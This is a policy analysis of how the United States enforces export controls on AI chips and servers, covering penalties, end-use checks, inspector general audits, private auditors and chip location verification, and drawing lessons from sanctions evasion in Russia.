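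Raising the fixed amount would hardly affect penalties for AI server sales. At $300,000 per server, twice the value of a two-server order is already $1.2 million, so the new figure would raise the maximum penalty only for single-server orders. To change the calculation for a large server maker, Congress would have to raise the multiple of the sale value, for example from two to four.

BIS could also impose tougher penalties under the present law. It fined Seagate $300 million when it could have fined it about $2.2 billion. A penalty of twice the sales is heavy when BIS imposes it, since few companies make that much profit on anything. For Applied Materials, it came to $252 million, about 1 per cent of the company's $25.8 billion revenue in 2022. But total revenue is a poor guide to whether breaking the law was profitable, and the penalty is better compared with the business the company was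 trying to protect. Kharon reports that Applied Materials feared licensing delays could put $1 billion of sales a year at risk. Compared with that, $252 million paid four years later looks more affordable.

According to Alvarez & Marsal, BIS also wants Congress to raise the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten. This would probably help more with AI servers, because a diverted server may run unnoticed in a Chinese data centre for years, and investigators then have to trace it through several foreign companies. Companies under investigation often agree to extend the present limit, but they can refuse. A longer limit would also leave honest companies uncertain for longer. BIS would have to lengthen the five-year record-keeping rule too, or it could accuse a company over a sale after the company had lawfully thrown away the papers that might clear it.

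Critics say BIS is punishing companies while doing less to help them comply. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes government training and outreach slowing as penalties rise. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), also from CSIS, finds the Commerce Department engaging less with industry. Miller & Chevalier also report less public engagement, which they link partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. However, BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15 per cent more than the year before, though some of these may have been about rules that BIS had announced, suspended or declined to enforce.

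Three of the four large cases began with a company misreading the rules, so the critics have a fair point. Their case is strongest on Applied Materials, where BIS enforced a distinction between American and foreign products that it had never defined. Fenwick notes that even after the settlement, exporters do not know how much foreign work or material is enough to make a product foreign. A published answer would be cheaper than another investigation. But the company could have asked BIS before it moved the work to Korea, and it had a strong commercial reason not to ask.

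Better guidance would have helped Bosch less, because its suppliers had already explained the rule. Bosch needed more compliance staff and a managing director who took suppliers' warnings seriously, and a large fine is a reasonable way to get other companies to have both. Coastal PVA, by contrast, had no formal compliance procedures and told BIS that it did not know its sales to SMIC needed a licence. Small resellers of AI servers probably include similar companies. An hour of training might prevent violations that the threat of a fine cannot, because the owners do not know the rule exists.

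## Inspections by the government and by private auditors

Fines and reporting duties depend on someone finding out where the servers actually are, but BIS gets most of its information from companies that have reasons to describe their own sales favourably. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip controls rest on the assumption that officials can verify the user after a sale and detect diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either. BIS relies mainly on end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign company to see whether the customer is genuine and whether the goods are at the location given in the paperwork.

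### The officers BIS can send

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 per cent of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number of these officers at 12 in June 2025, so each of them made roughly

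1,840 × 88% ÷ 12 ≈ 135 checks a year

That is between two and three a week for everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. BIS gives no separate figure for AI chips and servers. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips. It also reports that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That region includes Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026.

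The numbers have since improved. Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, told a House committee in July, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, that 25 enforcement officials were stationed abroad and that the enforcement unit had a budget of $122 million and 299 positions. The penalty on Applied Materials would have paid for the unit for two years, but BIS does not keep the fines it imposes. According to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads.

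The administration has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement in 2027, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. If those officials all worked at the 2025 pace, they could make nearly 8,800 checks a year. The request for BIS as a whole is $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*.

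It is hard to judge whether that would be enough, because BIS has not worked out how many people or checks it needs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. BIS decides what staff to request one year at a time. BIS also has more to verify under the November 2026 rule, including whether the American companies exempt from the new licence requirement really are American and still have the servers.

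### Visits inside China

BIS officers can inspect a Chinese company only with the cooperation of China's commerce ministry. The ministry arranges the visits and takes part in them, and for long periods before 2022 it delayed or blocked them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes American exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List.

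The threat seems to have worked, since BIS approved 62 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the following year. The new chip controls, which BIS issued in the same month as the threat, may also have given it more reason to ask for visits. The number fell to 174 in 2024.

A visit arranged by the host government is still a weak test, because the company knows the inspectors are coming. In the Super Micro case, a day's notice was allegedly enough to relabel replicas. Visits in China are also of little use against smuggling through Southeast Asia, because officers in China start from export records that name a Chinese recipient, while the record for a smuggled server names a company in Malaysia or Singapore. The visits are more useful for checking who uses the H200s that BIS has begun to license for China.

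### The inspector general's audits

The Commerce Department's inspector general, who investigates the department's own agencies, published two reports on these checks in 2026. The one on China, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. Exporters made more than nine million shipments there in those five years, so BIS approved one check for about every 14,600 shipments.

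BIS's files still listed 99 of the 642 checks as open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Officers had made most of the other 76 visits, but BIS staff had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, as they should have within five or ten days. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for more than two. Because of these delays, staff failed to open a preliminary investigation in five cases, and in 13 they left Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results off an internal watch list. BIS managers learned about the overdue checks from the auditors. BIS's computer system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to look up each check by hand.

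The published version redacts what the goods were. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million in total. That is less than the price of six AI servers at the $300,000 each assumed earlier, so they cannot have included a large server order. The audit is evidence of how BIS manages inspections in general, and it covers the years before most of the large server cases.

BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to track every check from approval to closure and to report overdue ones to the head of enforcement. It rejected the conclusion that it "has not taken adequate action", arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. That objection has some merit, since neither the Cadence case nor the Super Micro indictment is known to have started with a routine visit. But the Office of Inspector General replied that these checks are BIS's main way of confirming that goods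 have not been diverted. BIS also has the resources for so few visits that it should not ignore their results.

The second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), on Russia and Belarus, raises a more basic problem with how BIS decides where to look. Auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets, and a senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". Most did not say that they used BIS's guide to high-risk shipments, and one was not familiar with it. One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years.

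The auditors also reviewed the files on 157 checks. For 111 of them, the system lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit, and for seven the staff could find no documents. These records matter for AI servers because an inspector who returns to a data centre a year later needs to know which serial numbers a colleague saw on the first visit. The inspector general had already criticised BIS's selection methods in 2020, and BIS had responded by writing guides that mostly explained how to enter data.

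In its defence, BIS pointed out that almost 20 per cent of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus did not end with a clean result. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 cases and could not complete the check in another 94. This rate is a poor guide to exports in general, because BIS picked these shipments for looking suspicious, and a company that has moved office can fail a check without having diverted anything.

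BIS rejected one recommendation, to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that a fixed number would push officers to rush their visits. A bad target could do that, but BIS could estimate how many visits it would need for, say, a 50% chance of noticing a missing shipment without making that number a quota. Congress could use the estimate when deciding how many officers to fund.

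### Private auditors accredited by BIS

Aarne and Grunewald propose that private companies carry out most of the inspections. BIS would accredit audit firms and approve each firm's plan for checking hardware. A foreign importer of AI chips would have to choose and pay one of these firms. The auditor would visit the data centre at random times, compare the number of servers with the records, examine a few of them closely and report any sign of diversion to BIS. BIS could make these audits a condition of a licence, or exempt importers that hire an auditor from needing a licence. The auditors might be accounting firms, companies that already test and certify industrial goods, such as SGS, or new businesses.

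Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that auditors visit the larger sites more often. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of what the chips cost to buy. The implied cost of a visit is

$2.5 million ÷ (70 × 12) ≈ $3,000

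The estimate seems low for sending a technically competent person to Johor, even though it is meant as an upper limit. Even at ten times the estimate, the cost would be only 0.05 per cent of the purchase price, so expense is a poor objection to the plan, at least for large data centres.

The estimate of 70 inspections a month depends more heavily on where the chips are. Auditors would make 420 visits in six months. If the million chips were spread evenly over 1,000 sites, those visits would reach at most 42 per cent of the chips. Auditors can reach 95 per cent only if most chips are in a few hundred large data centres. That may be true of chips in general, but a reseller that plans to smuggle 50 servers has no reason to put them in a large data centre first. BIS would need to inspect small or new buyers at a higher rate, and those inspections would cost more per chip.

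An auditor also has to notice the diversion when it visits. If the auditor switches on *n* servers chosen at random, and a given share of all the servers are fakes, then

chance of finding a fake = 1 − (1 − share of fakes)ⁿ

If a fifth of a site's servers are fake, an inspector who tests 10 at random has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If only 2 per cent are fake, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Testing so few servers is therefore likely to expose a warehouse full of replicas but likely to miss a data centre that secretly sells a few machines.

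The plan would need some of BIS's own staff. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three people could set it up in two to five months and six to 14 could run it. BIS could probably spare these staff, and they would oversee far more inspections than they could carry out themselves.

Private visits also have a legal advantage abroad, because the importer agrees to them in a contract and the auditor need not be a foreign government official. In Singapore or Malaysia, this could save weeks of diplomatic correspondence. It may not help much in China, where police raided the Beijing office of the American due diligence firm Mintz Group in 2023 and detained five employees.

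#### When an auditor misses a diversion

Under the plan, BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved programme. The right treatment is less clear for an auditor that made every visit but certified replicas as real servers. If auditors were liable for the full value of the missing servers, few firms would take the work for $3,000 a visit, and those that did might be the ones with few assets to lose. But without any liability, auditors would have little reason to do more than the programme required.

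A negligence standard seems better for auditors. An auditor would pay if it missed something an ordinary test would have revealed, for example because nobody turned a server on, and would lose its accreditation for repeated failures. BIS could apply this standard more easily to auditors than to sellers because it would have approved the list of tests in advance.

A more serious weakness is that importers can choose their own auditor. A data centre that is diverting servers would look for the most lenient firm on BIS's list, and an honest one might do the same to save its staff trouble. Auditors would then compete by being cheap and lenient, and the firms that found the most problems would lose clients.

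### Experiments with auditors and inspections

Researchers have tested that arrangement in pollution audits. In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, certain factories must hire private firms to audit their pollution every year, and they used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in 473 factories, conducted with the state regulator.

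About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

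The lesson about who pays auditors should also apply to data centres, because an audit firm in Singapore that depends on its clients for next year's work has the same reason to please them as one in Gujarat. BIS could keep most of the IAPS plan but have importers pay a standard fee into a fund, and draw each auditor by lot from the accredited firms. If there were 840 private inspections a year for every million chips, BIS officers could repeat one in ten of them by making 84 visits, less than 5 per cent of the number of checks BIS made in 2025.

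Random assignment would remove some of the competition that Aarne and Grunewald want, because a firm could not win clients by having a better method. BIS could restore part of the incentive to develop better methods by giving more assignments to firms whose findings its own officers confirmed on repeat visits.

Other parts of the trial may apply less well to audits of servers. The trial changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the pay or the repeat measurements. Repeat visits are also less informative for servers. An engineer who returns to a factory chimney a few weeks later can measure roughly the same emissions, but a company can move servers in one night, so finding them gone on a second visit does not prove that the first auditor lied. Gujarat's regulator also had legal power to close any of the factories, whereas BIS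 would rely on a foreign company's wish to keep buying American chips.

The same researchers later tested whether more inspections help. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate at some Gujarat factories, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance improved only slightly. They estimated that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, because officials had a good idea which factories polluted the most.

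BIS would probably get more from visiting suspicious customers than from visiting customers at random, but only if it can tell which ones are suspicious, and the inspector general doubts that it can. Some random visits are still worth making because they deter large, respectable buyers from breaking the rules and would show BIS whether it suspects the right customers.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied Indonesian villages that were building roads and normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. When officials told some villages that they were certain to be audited, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points, but most of the losses continued. A village head could expect an audit and still doubt that the auditors would prove anything. A smuggler who has passed one inspection might have the same doubt about the next.

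### Ten methods of checking

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways of verifying exports that they think BIS, exporters or private auditors could start within about a year. They rate each on how well established it is, how reliably it would detect a violation and how much access it requires.

| Method | What it involves | In use already? | Effectiveness | Intrusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Tracing a sample of chips through contracts and shipping papers | Partly | Low | No |
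| On-site inspections | Visiting the data centre and matching serial numbers | Yes | High | Yes |
| Remote video inspections | Watching the servers through fixed cameras | Partly | Medium | Somewhat, during installation |
| Video walkthroughs | Directing the site's staff around with a camera | Partly | Medium | Somewhat |
| Random return requests | Ordering the owner to send in a particular chip at short notice | No | High | Somewhat |
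| Location checks | Timing a chip's replies to known servers | No | High | No |
| Stricter customer checks | Investigating owners, directors and sites before a sale | Yes | Medium | No |
| Audits of customer checks | Reviewing whether the exporter did them properly | Partly | Medium | No |
| Line-of-business checks | Comparing the stated use with the customer's ordinary business | Partly | Low | No |
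| Audits of rented computing power | Reviewing a cloud company's usage and billing records | No | Medium | Somewhat |

The ratings are the authors' judgement, and nobody has tested the methods against people trying to evade them. A "high" rating means state-backed buyers, companies using shell firms and professional smugglers would all struggle to evade the method. On-site inspections deserve that rating only if the inspectors do more than read labels. BIS could gather some evidence by hiring a team to place replicas in a cooperating data centre and counting how many each method detects.

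BIS could also make random return requests. It would keep a register of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random, and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip already in China would be hard to bring back in time. Ten requests would have an 89 per cent chance of exposing a company that had sold a fifth of its chips, by the same calculation as for testing servers.

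Data centre operators would dislike removing working chips, but they already replace faulty ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. BIS could also lend the owner a substitute. Embassies would bear the larger burden, since they would need secure storage and staff who can tell a genuine chip from a relabelled one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

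A video inspection is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that software can generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking an employee to open a particular server or hold up a code. Fixed cameras have worked in nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses them to watch stored material between visits.

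IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the sites that the country had declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. AI server inspections could fail in the same way. If BIS sends every auditor to a registered data centre, it may confirm that the registered servers are present while unregistered ones run somewhere else. The manufacturer knows how many servers it made, so officials can use serial numbers to look for the ones that no data centre has reported.

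Audits of rented computing power have become more useful since Avellar and Grunewald wrote, because the November rule limits how much capacity a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The audit they describe would add up the calculations that each customer's chips performed:

total calculations = peak speed × share of capacity in use × seconds in use × number of chips

The November threshold concerns capacity rather than this total. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a week and one that rented them for a year would both exceed the threshold of about 758 chips, though the second could do 52 times as much work. An auditor would therefore need to know the largest number of chips that Chinese customers rented at any one time, as well as the yearly bill. The auditor would also need records from several cloud companies to detect a customer that split its work among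 them.

### Timing a chip's replies

Location checks are the only method of the ten that could cover nearly every working chip all the time. Recent AI chips contain a secret key that identifies them. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip uses its key to sign a reply, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be close to the landmark.

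Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so

greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the message travels both ways. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, which is consistent with its being in a data centre in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

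A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or may be next door on a congested network. Real connections also take detours, so the calculated distance is usually larger than the true one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method "relatively low precision". It can show that a chip is somewhere around Singapore, but it cannot identify the building. For most of Southeast Asia, this precision is enough to rule out China, which is what BIS most needs to know. Near a Chinese border, the method might not show which country the chip is in unless a landmark were close by.

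The cost is small. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software on the chip and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The upper estimate for the landmarks is about the price of 42 AI servers a year.

Location checks work only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. They can't locate a server while it is on a ship or in a warehouse, which is when the servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly repackaged. But if a data centre in Malaysia took delivery of 100 servers in March and none had replied by September, an official would have good reason to visit. BIS would have to set a deadline for replies that allowed for companies that honestly keep servers in stock. Like every other method on the list, location checks can be fooled by someone with enough skill and money, so they are best used to decide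 where to send inspectors.

Nvidia has built its own version, which estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with servers that Nvidia runs. The company planned to introduce it as optional software on its Blackwell chips, but has since decided to make it compulsory for foreign neoclouds. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that this kind of tracking would take two to four years, so at least the basic technology arrived sooner than some researchers expected.

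### What the makers object to

Chip makers object to compulsory tracking mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no "kill switches" or "backdoors" and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments would learn to use them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny having such features emphatically, because China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier to explain whether its H20 chip contained them.

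The objection is strong against a device that can switch a chip off remotely, but weaker against location checks, which need only a signed reply and a clock. These checks give an outsider no control over the chip and no view of the customer's data. Any extra software can still contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit, though independent researchers could look for them if the maker published the code. A flaw in a program that can only answer messages would also do less damage than one in a program that can stop a data centre.

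Makers also worry that foreign customers will buy from someone else if American chips report their location to an American company. A government ministry in Jakarta, for example, could reasonably dislike that. The risk is harder to take seriously now that Nvidia has imposed the same condition on its own customers. A rule that applied to every American maker would at least prevent any of them from winning business by leaving out the tracking.

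A third complaint is that Congress might force companies to adopt technology before it is ready. The Chip Security Act partly addresses this by requiring techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. Lawmakers could also apply the requirement first to newer chips that already have the necessary keys, and leave older ones to inspectors.

Location checks also weaken Jensen Huang's argument that Nvidia is too far from the final buyer to control diversion. A chip responds to a landmark server no matter how many companies have resold it, so Nvidia could learn that the chip was far from Malaysia without knowing who owned it.

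BIS should not leave the results entirely to Nvidia. If Nvidia runs the landmarks and reads the replies, it will be checking its own customers and, much like the old Gujarat auditors, could lose a paying client. BIS could require makers to report failed checks to it automatically, and it could run a few landmarks of its own. It could also send officers to a small random sample of the data centres whose chips had replied on time.

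## Trade data on controlled goods reaching Russia

Nobody has yet tried regular audits or location checks on a large scale against AI chip smugglers, so evidence on whether sellers can police their distributors has to come partly from other goods. The largest recent test is Russia. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and other allies restricted exports of the electronics that Russia's arms industry needed. Manufacturers sell many of these products through distributors, as they do AI servers. Customs records suggest that the restrictions reduced Russia's supplies and raised their prices, but that a large trade continued through third countries.

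### How much still arrives

The allies share a list of 50 types of "common high priority" goods that Russia needs for its weapons, from processors to bearings and machine tools. KSE Institute (2024), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, found from Russian customs records that Russia imported $8.77 billion worth of such goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions.

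The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) gives more of the study's figures. Russia's imports of these goods fell by about 45 per cent, from $1.04 billion a month before the sanctions to $565 million a month in the six months after them. Over the next six months, imports returned to roughly their old level. The Senate report's average for 2023 is $932 million a month, slightly more than KSE's ten-month total implies.

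By early 2024, a Ukrainian government agency had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them of US origin. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons and their parts, told the subcommittee that a growing share of the American chips it found dated from after the invasion, though some of the components the agency documented could have been in Russian warehouses since before the war.

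KSE's newer figures make the controls look much more effective. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) report in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period. In the July edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) find that imports have still not recovered to their pre-war level. Direct sales from the allied countries have almost disappeared, and China's share has risen from 25–30 per cent to 75–85 per cent.

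However, the two sets of figures come from different sources. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data in 2022, and the records researchers can get unofficially have been incomplete since 2023. The tracker therefore uses what other countries report selling to Russia. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of these goods in 2023, publishes no product-level figures, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Countries under American pressure also have a reason to hide their sales. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion.

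The sources can differ widely. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia* compares them for the most sensitive chips. The selling countries reported exports to Russia in 2022 and 2023 at a third to a half of the earlier level, while Russian customs records show imports rising. The reported fall of more than half is therefore probably too large, but it is hard to say by how much because the Russian records became incomplete just as the later figures began.

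Comparing values also hides a fall in quantity if prices have risen. If Russia spent 10 per cent less and paid 50 per cent more for each item, then

quantity compared with before = 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 60 per cent

Russia would have received 40 per cent fewer goods while its arms factories needed more of them. A return to the old level of spending is therefore weaker evidence that the controls failed than it appears.

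*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) deals with some of these problems by comparing restricted goods with unrestricted ones in Russian customs records up to December 2023. Relative to other trade, imports of sanctioned products from countries that had banned their export to Russia fell by 55 per cent, while imports of sanctioned products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 per cent. Total imports of sanctioned products still fell by 27 per cent, so the new supply replaced about half of the lost imports. Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue.

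These estimates cover about 6,000 product codes, many of them unrelated to weapons, so the fall in battlefield goods could be larger or smaller than 27 per cent. They are still the best evidence that export controls can do serious damage even when many controlled goods get through.

The customs records list both the country that shipped a product and the country where it originated, so Egorov and colleagues could tell whether China was selling its own goods or re-exporting another country's. Almost all of the increase from friendlier countries was rerouted trade, and about two-thirds originated in countries that had imposed sanctions. Emlinger and Lefebvre found in *Working Around Sanctions* (2025) that for 73 per cent of strategic products, increased sales from other countries fully replaced what the sanctioning countries no longer sold. Together, the two studies suggest that many of the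 replacements were Western products shipped through other countries.

That seems especially likely for processors. Chinese suppliers almost completely replaced the allies' sales of static converters, a simpler electrical component, but not their sales of processors and controllers. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that Hong Kong took over much of that trade, possibly by passing on chips from allied countries. Even so, Hong Kong's sales of the most sensitive chips hardly match what the Netherlands alone used to supply. Russia had also prepared for the loss. Its monthly imports of these chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million during 2021 to $63 million that December, two months before the invasion.

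### Goods that vanished on the way

Some of the rerouted goods were meant to cross Russia on their way to its neighbours. A German exporter might sell a machine to a buyer in Kyrgyzstan and send it by lorry through Russia. German customs would record the export, but if the lorry unloaded in Russia, Kyrgyz customs would record no import.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares EU and UK records of exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, with those countries' import records. Before 2022 the figures usually matched. In each of 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion worth of goods recorded as exports was missing from the import records, about half of the abnormal increase in exports to these countries.

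To separate evasion from ordinary growth in trade, they made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned and other goods, and these three countries and the rest of the world. In simplified form,

extra exports = (growth in sanctioned goods − growth in other goods) in the three countries − the same difference elsewhere

On this measure, trade in sanctioned goods grew by an extra 20 to 45 per cent. There was no such extra growth before the war, and the new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

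The widely reported sales through the three countries equalled only about 10 per cent of the direct exports that the EU and UK lost. Russia's trade with China and Turkey mattered more. But the three countries' share was much higher for hundreds of individual products, so a particular chip could still be reaching Russia in serious quantities even though the total is small.

In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of goods with military uses through Russia. The amount of these goods going missing then fell somewhat relative to other goods. The threat of sanctions on middlemen was growing at the same time, so the ban may not explain the whole drop. But it closed a specific route without requiring exporters to guess what their customers intended.

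The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* describes six buyers that came under sanctions only in 2024, after they had imported more than $65 million worth of the most sensitive chips.

### What Russia pays

Export controls that cannot stop a product can still make it more expensive. In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) measured this effect using the brand names in Russian customs records. Their data count a Western phone made in China and sold by a Hong Kong trader as a Western product, whereas ordinary trade statistics would show only a Chinese phone. After the sanctions, prices of Western brands rose by 20 to 25 per cent more than those of other brands of the same product. By 2023, sales through middlemen in neutral countries had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade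 in industrial goods and goods with military uses.

Emlinger and Lefebvre found that prices of strategic products rose much more, by 122 per cent. They attribute the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to sellers taking advantage of reduced competition, and to a lesser extent to transport and insurance costs. Russia's new suppliers charged less than its old ones, which probably means their products were worse.

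Risinger and Hilgenstock report that in 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300 per cent for high-priority goods, or four times what China's other customers paid. Across all suppliers, though, Russia's premium over worldwide prices was below 50 per cent for most of the war.

| Study | Goods | Compared with | Extra price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands | Other brands of the same product | About 20–25% |
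| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic products | The same product and origin before the invasion | 122% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods from China | What China's other customers paid in 2025 | About 300% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods from all suppliers | World prices, for most of the war | Below 50% |

The last two rows can both be right because they compare Russia's prices with different benchmarks. China usually sells more cheaply than the world average, so Russia can pay China far more than other customers do and still not pay much above the world price. Part of the 300 per cent may also reflect quality, because one customs code can cover both a cheap component and an expensive one. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, so the increase in the premium since then is better evidence of the controls' effect than its level.

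A high premium costs Russia money, but it also rewards people who evade the controls. A trader who can charge double has a good reason to set up another company when the first one is blacklisted.

### What four American chip makers did

Many Western companies announced that they were leaving Russia, but a company can stop its own sales much more easily than its distributors' sales. In the study of brand names, imports fell most for companies that withdrew completely. However, neutral middlemen's share of the trade in those companies' brands rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 21 for companies that largely carried on.

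The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent a year examining how AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments dealt with this problem. Its staff chose these four American chip makers because their products kept turning up in Russian weapons. The report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, does not find that any of the four broke the law. It draws on the companies' own documents and sales data, which outsiders rarely see.

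The companies' sales figures alone should have worried them. Between 2021 and 2023, the total number of chips they exported to Kazakhstan grew more than 550-fold, to Armenia nearly 12-fold, and to Turkey 2.4-fold. The starting figure for Kazakhstan was small, and a new factory can change a small country's imports quickly. Still, a compliance officer who compared sales by country each quarter would have had good reason to ask why exports had grown so much.

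Early in 2024, BIS gave each of the four companies customs data and asked it to check the names against its records of customers and distributors' customers. All four found buyers that might be supplying Russia. AMD found another 11 suspicious companies when it ran a special search in its screening software. The companies could have checked customs data earlier, because similar data had been available commercially and through KSE. After KSE published a report in June 2023, several banks contacted it about its data, but no chip maker did.

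Texas Instruments had weaker checks at the start of a sale. It compared new customers with government blacklists and its own lists, and generally used more sophisticated software only if a name matched. Its website let people buy chips without naming the end user. When BIS asked about an online buyer who seemed to be supplying Russia, the company could provide little more than a ticked box stating that the chips were not for military use.

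Conflict Armament Research also sent the companies tracing requests. Its investigators photograph a chip from a downed missile or drone and ask the maker when it made the chip and who bought it. A good answer can identify the distributor that sold the chip, and governments can then cut off the buyer.

| Company | Answers to tracing requests | Checks on distributors' export controls |
|---|---|---|
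| AMD | Useful answers, within about three or four months | Part of its distributor audits, but not for every distributor each year |
| Analog Devices | Had not engaged with 20 requests by March 2024 | Part of its distributor audits; planned to cover every distributor yearly from fiscal 2025 |
| Intel | Answered 31, after between one and 14 months | No routine export control audits |
| Texas Instruments | No substantive answers to more than 100 requests by July 2024 | No routine export control audits |

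Even when companies answered investigators, their answers could be useless. When asked about distributors, Intel referred investigators to the list of authorised distributors on its website. Texas Instruments began looking for answers only when the subcommittee was about to publicly question a witness from Conflict Armament Research.

None of the four companies audited its whole export control programme every year, as BIS recommends. In July 2023 someone sent Texas Instruments photographs of boxes that were supposedly going to Russia through a customer of its largest distributor. The company investigated and blocked the customer but did not audit the distributor, although its contract gave it the right to. An AMD audit official told the subcommittee that such audits were "not difficult".

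Analog Devices' experience suggests that a manufacturer can find doubtful buyers beyond its direct customers if it assigns people to look for them. After the invasion, the company reviewed its programme, stopped selling to brokers and set up a team to look for suspicious resales. The team blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal year 2023. Some of those customers may have been innocent, and others may have bought the same chips elsewhere, so the figure does not measure how many chips the team kept out of Russia.

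### The EU's contract clause and duty of best efforts

The EU requires its exporters of high-priority goods, firearms and certain aviation products to put a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts. The European Commission (2024) says this should deter foreign buyers from redirecting goods because they could face contractual penalties.

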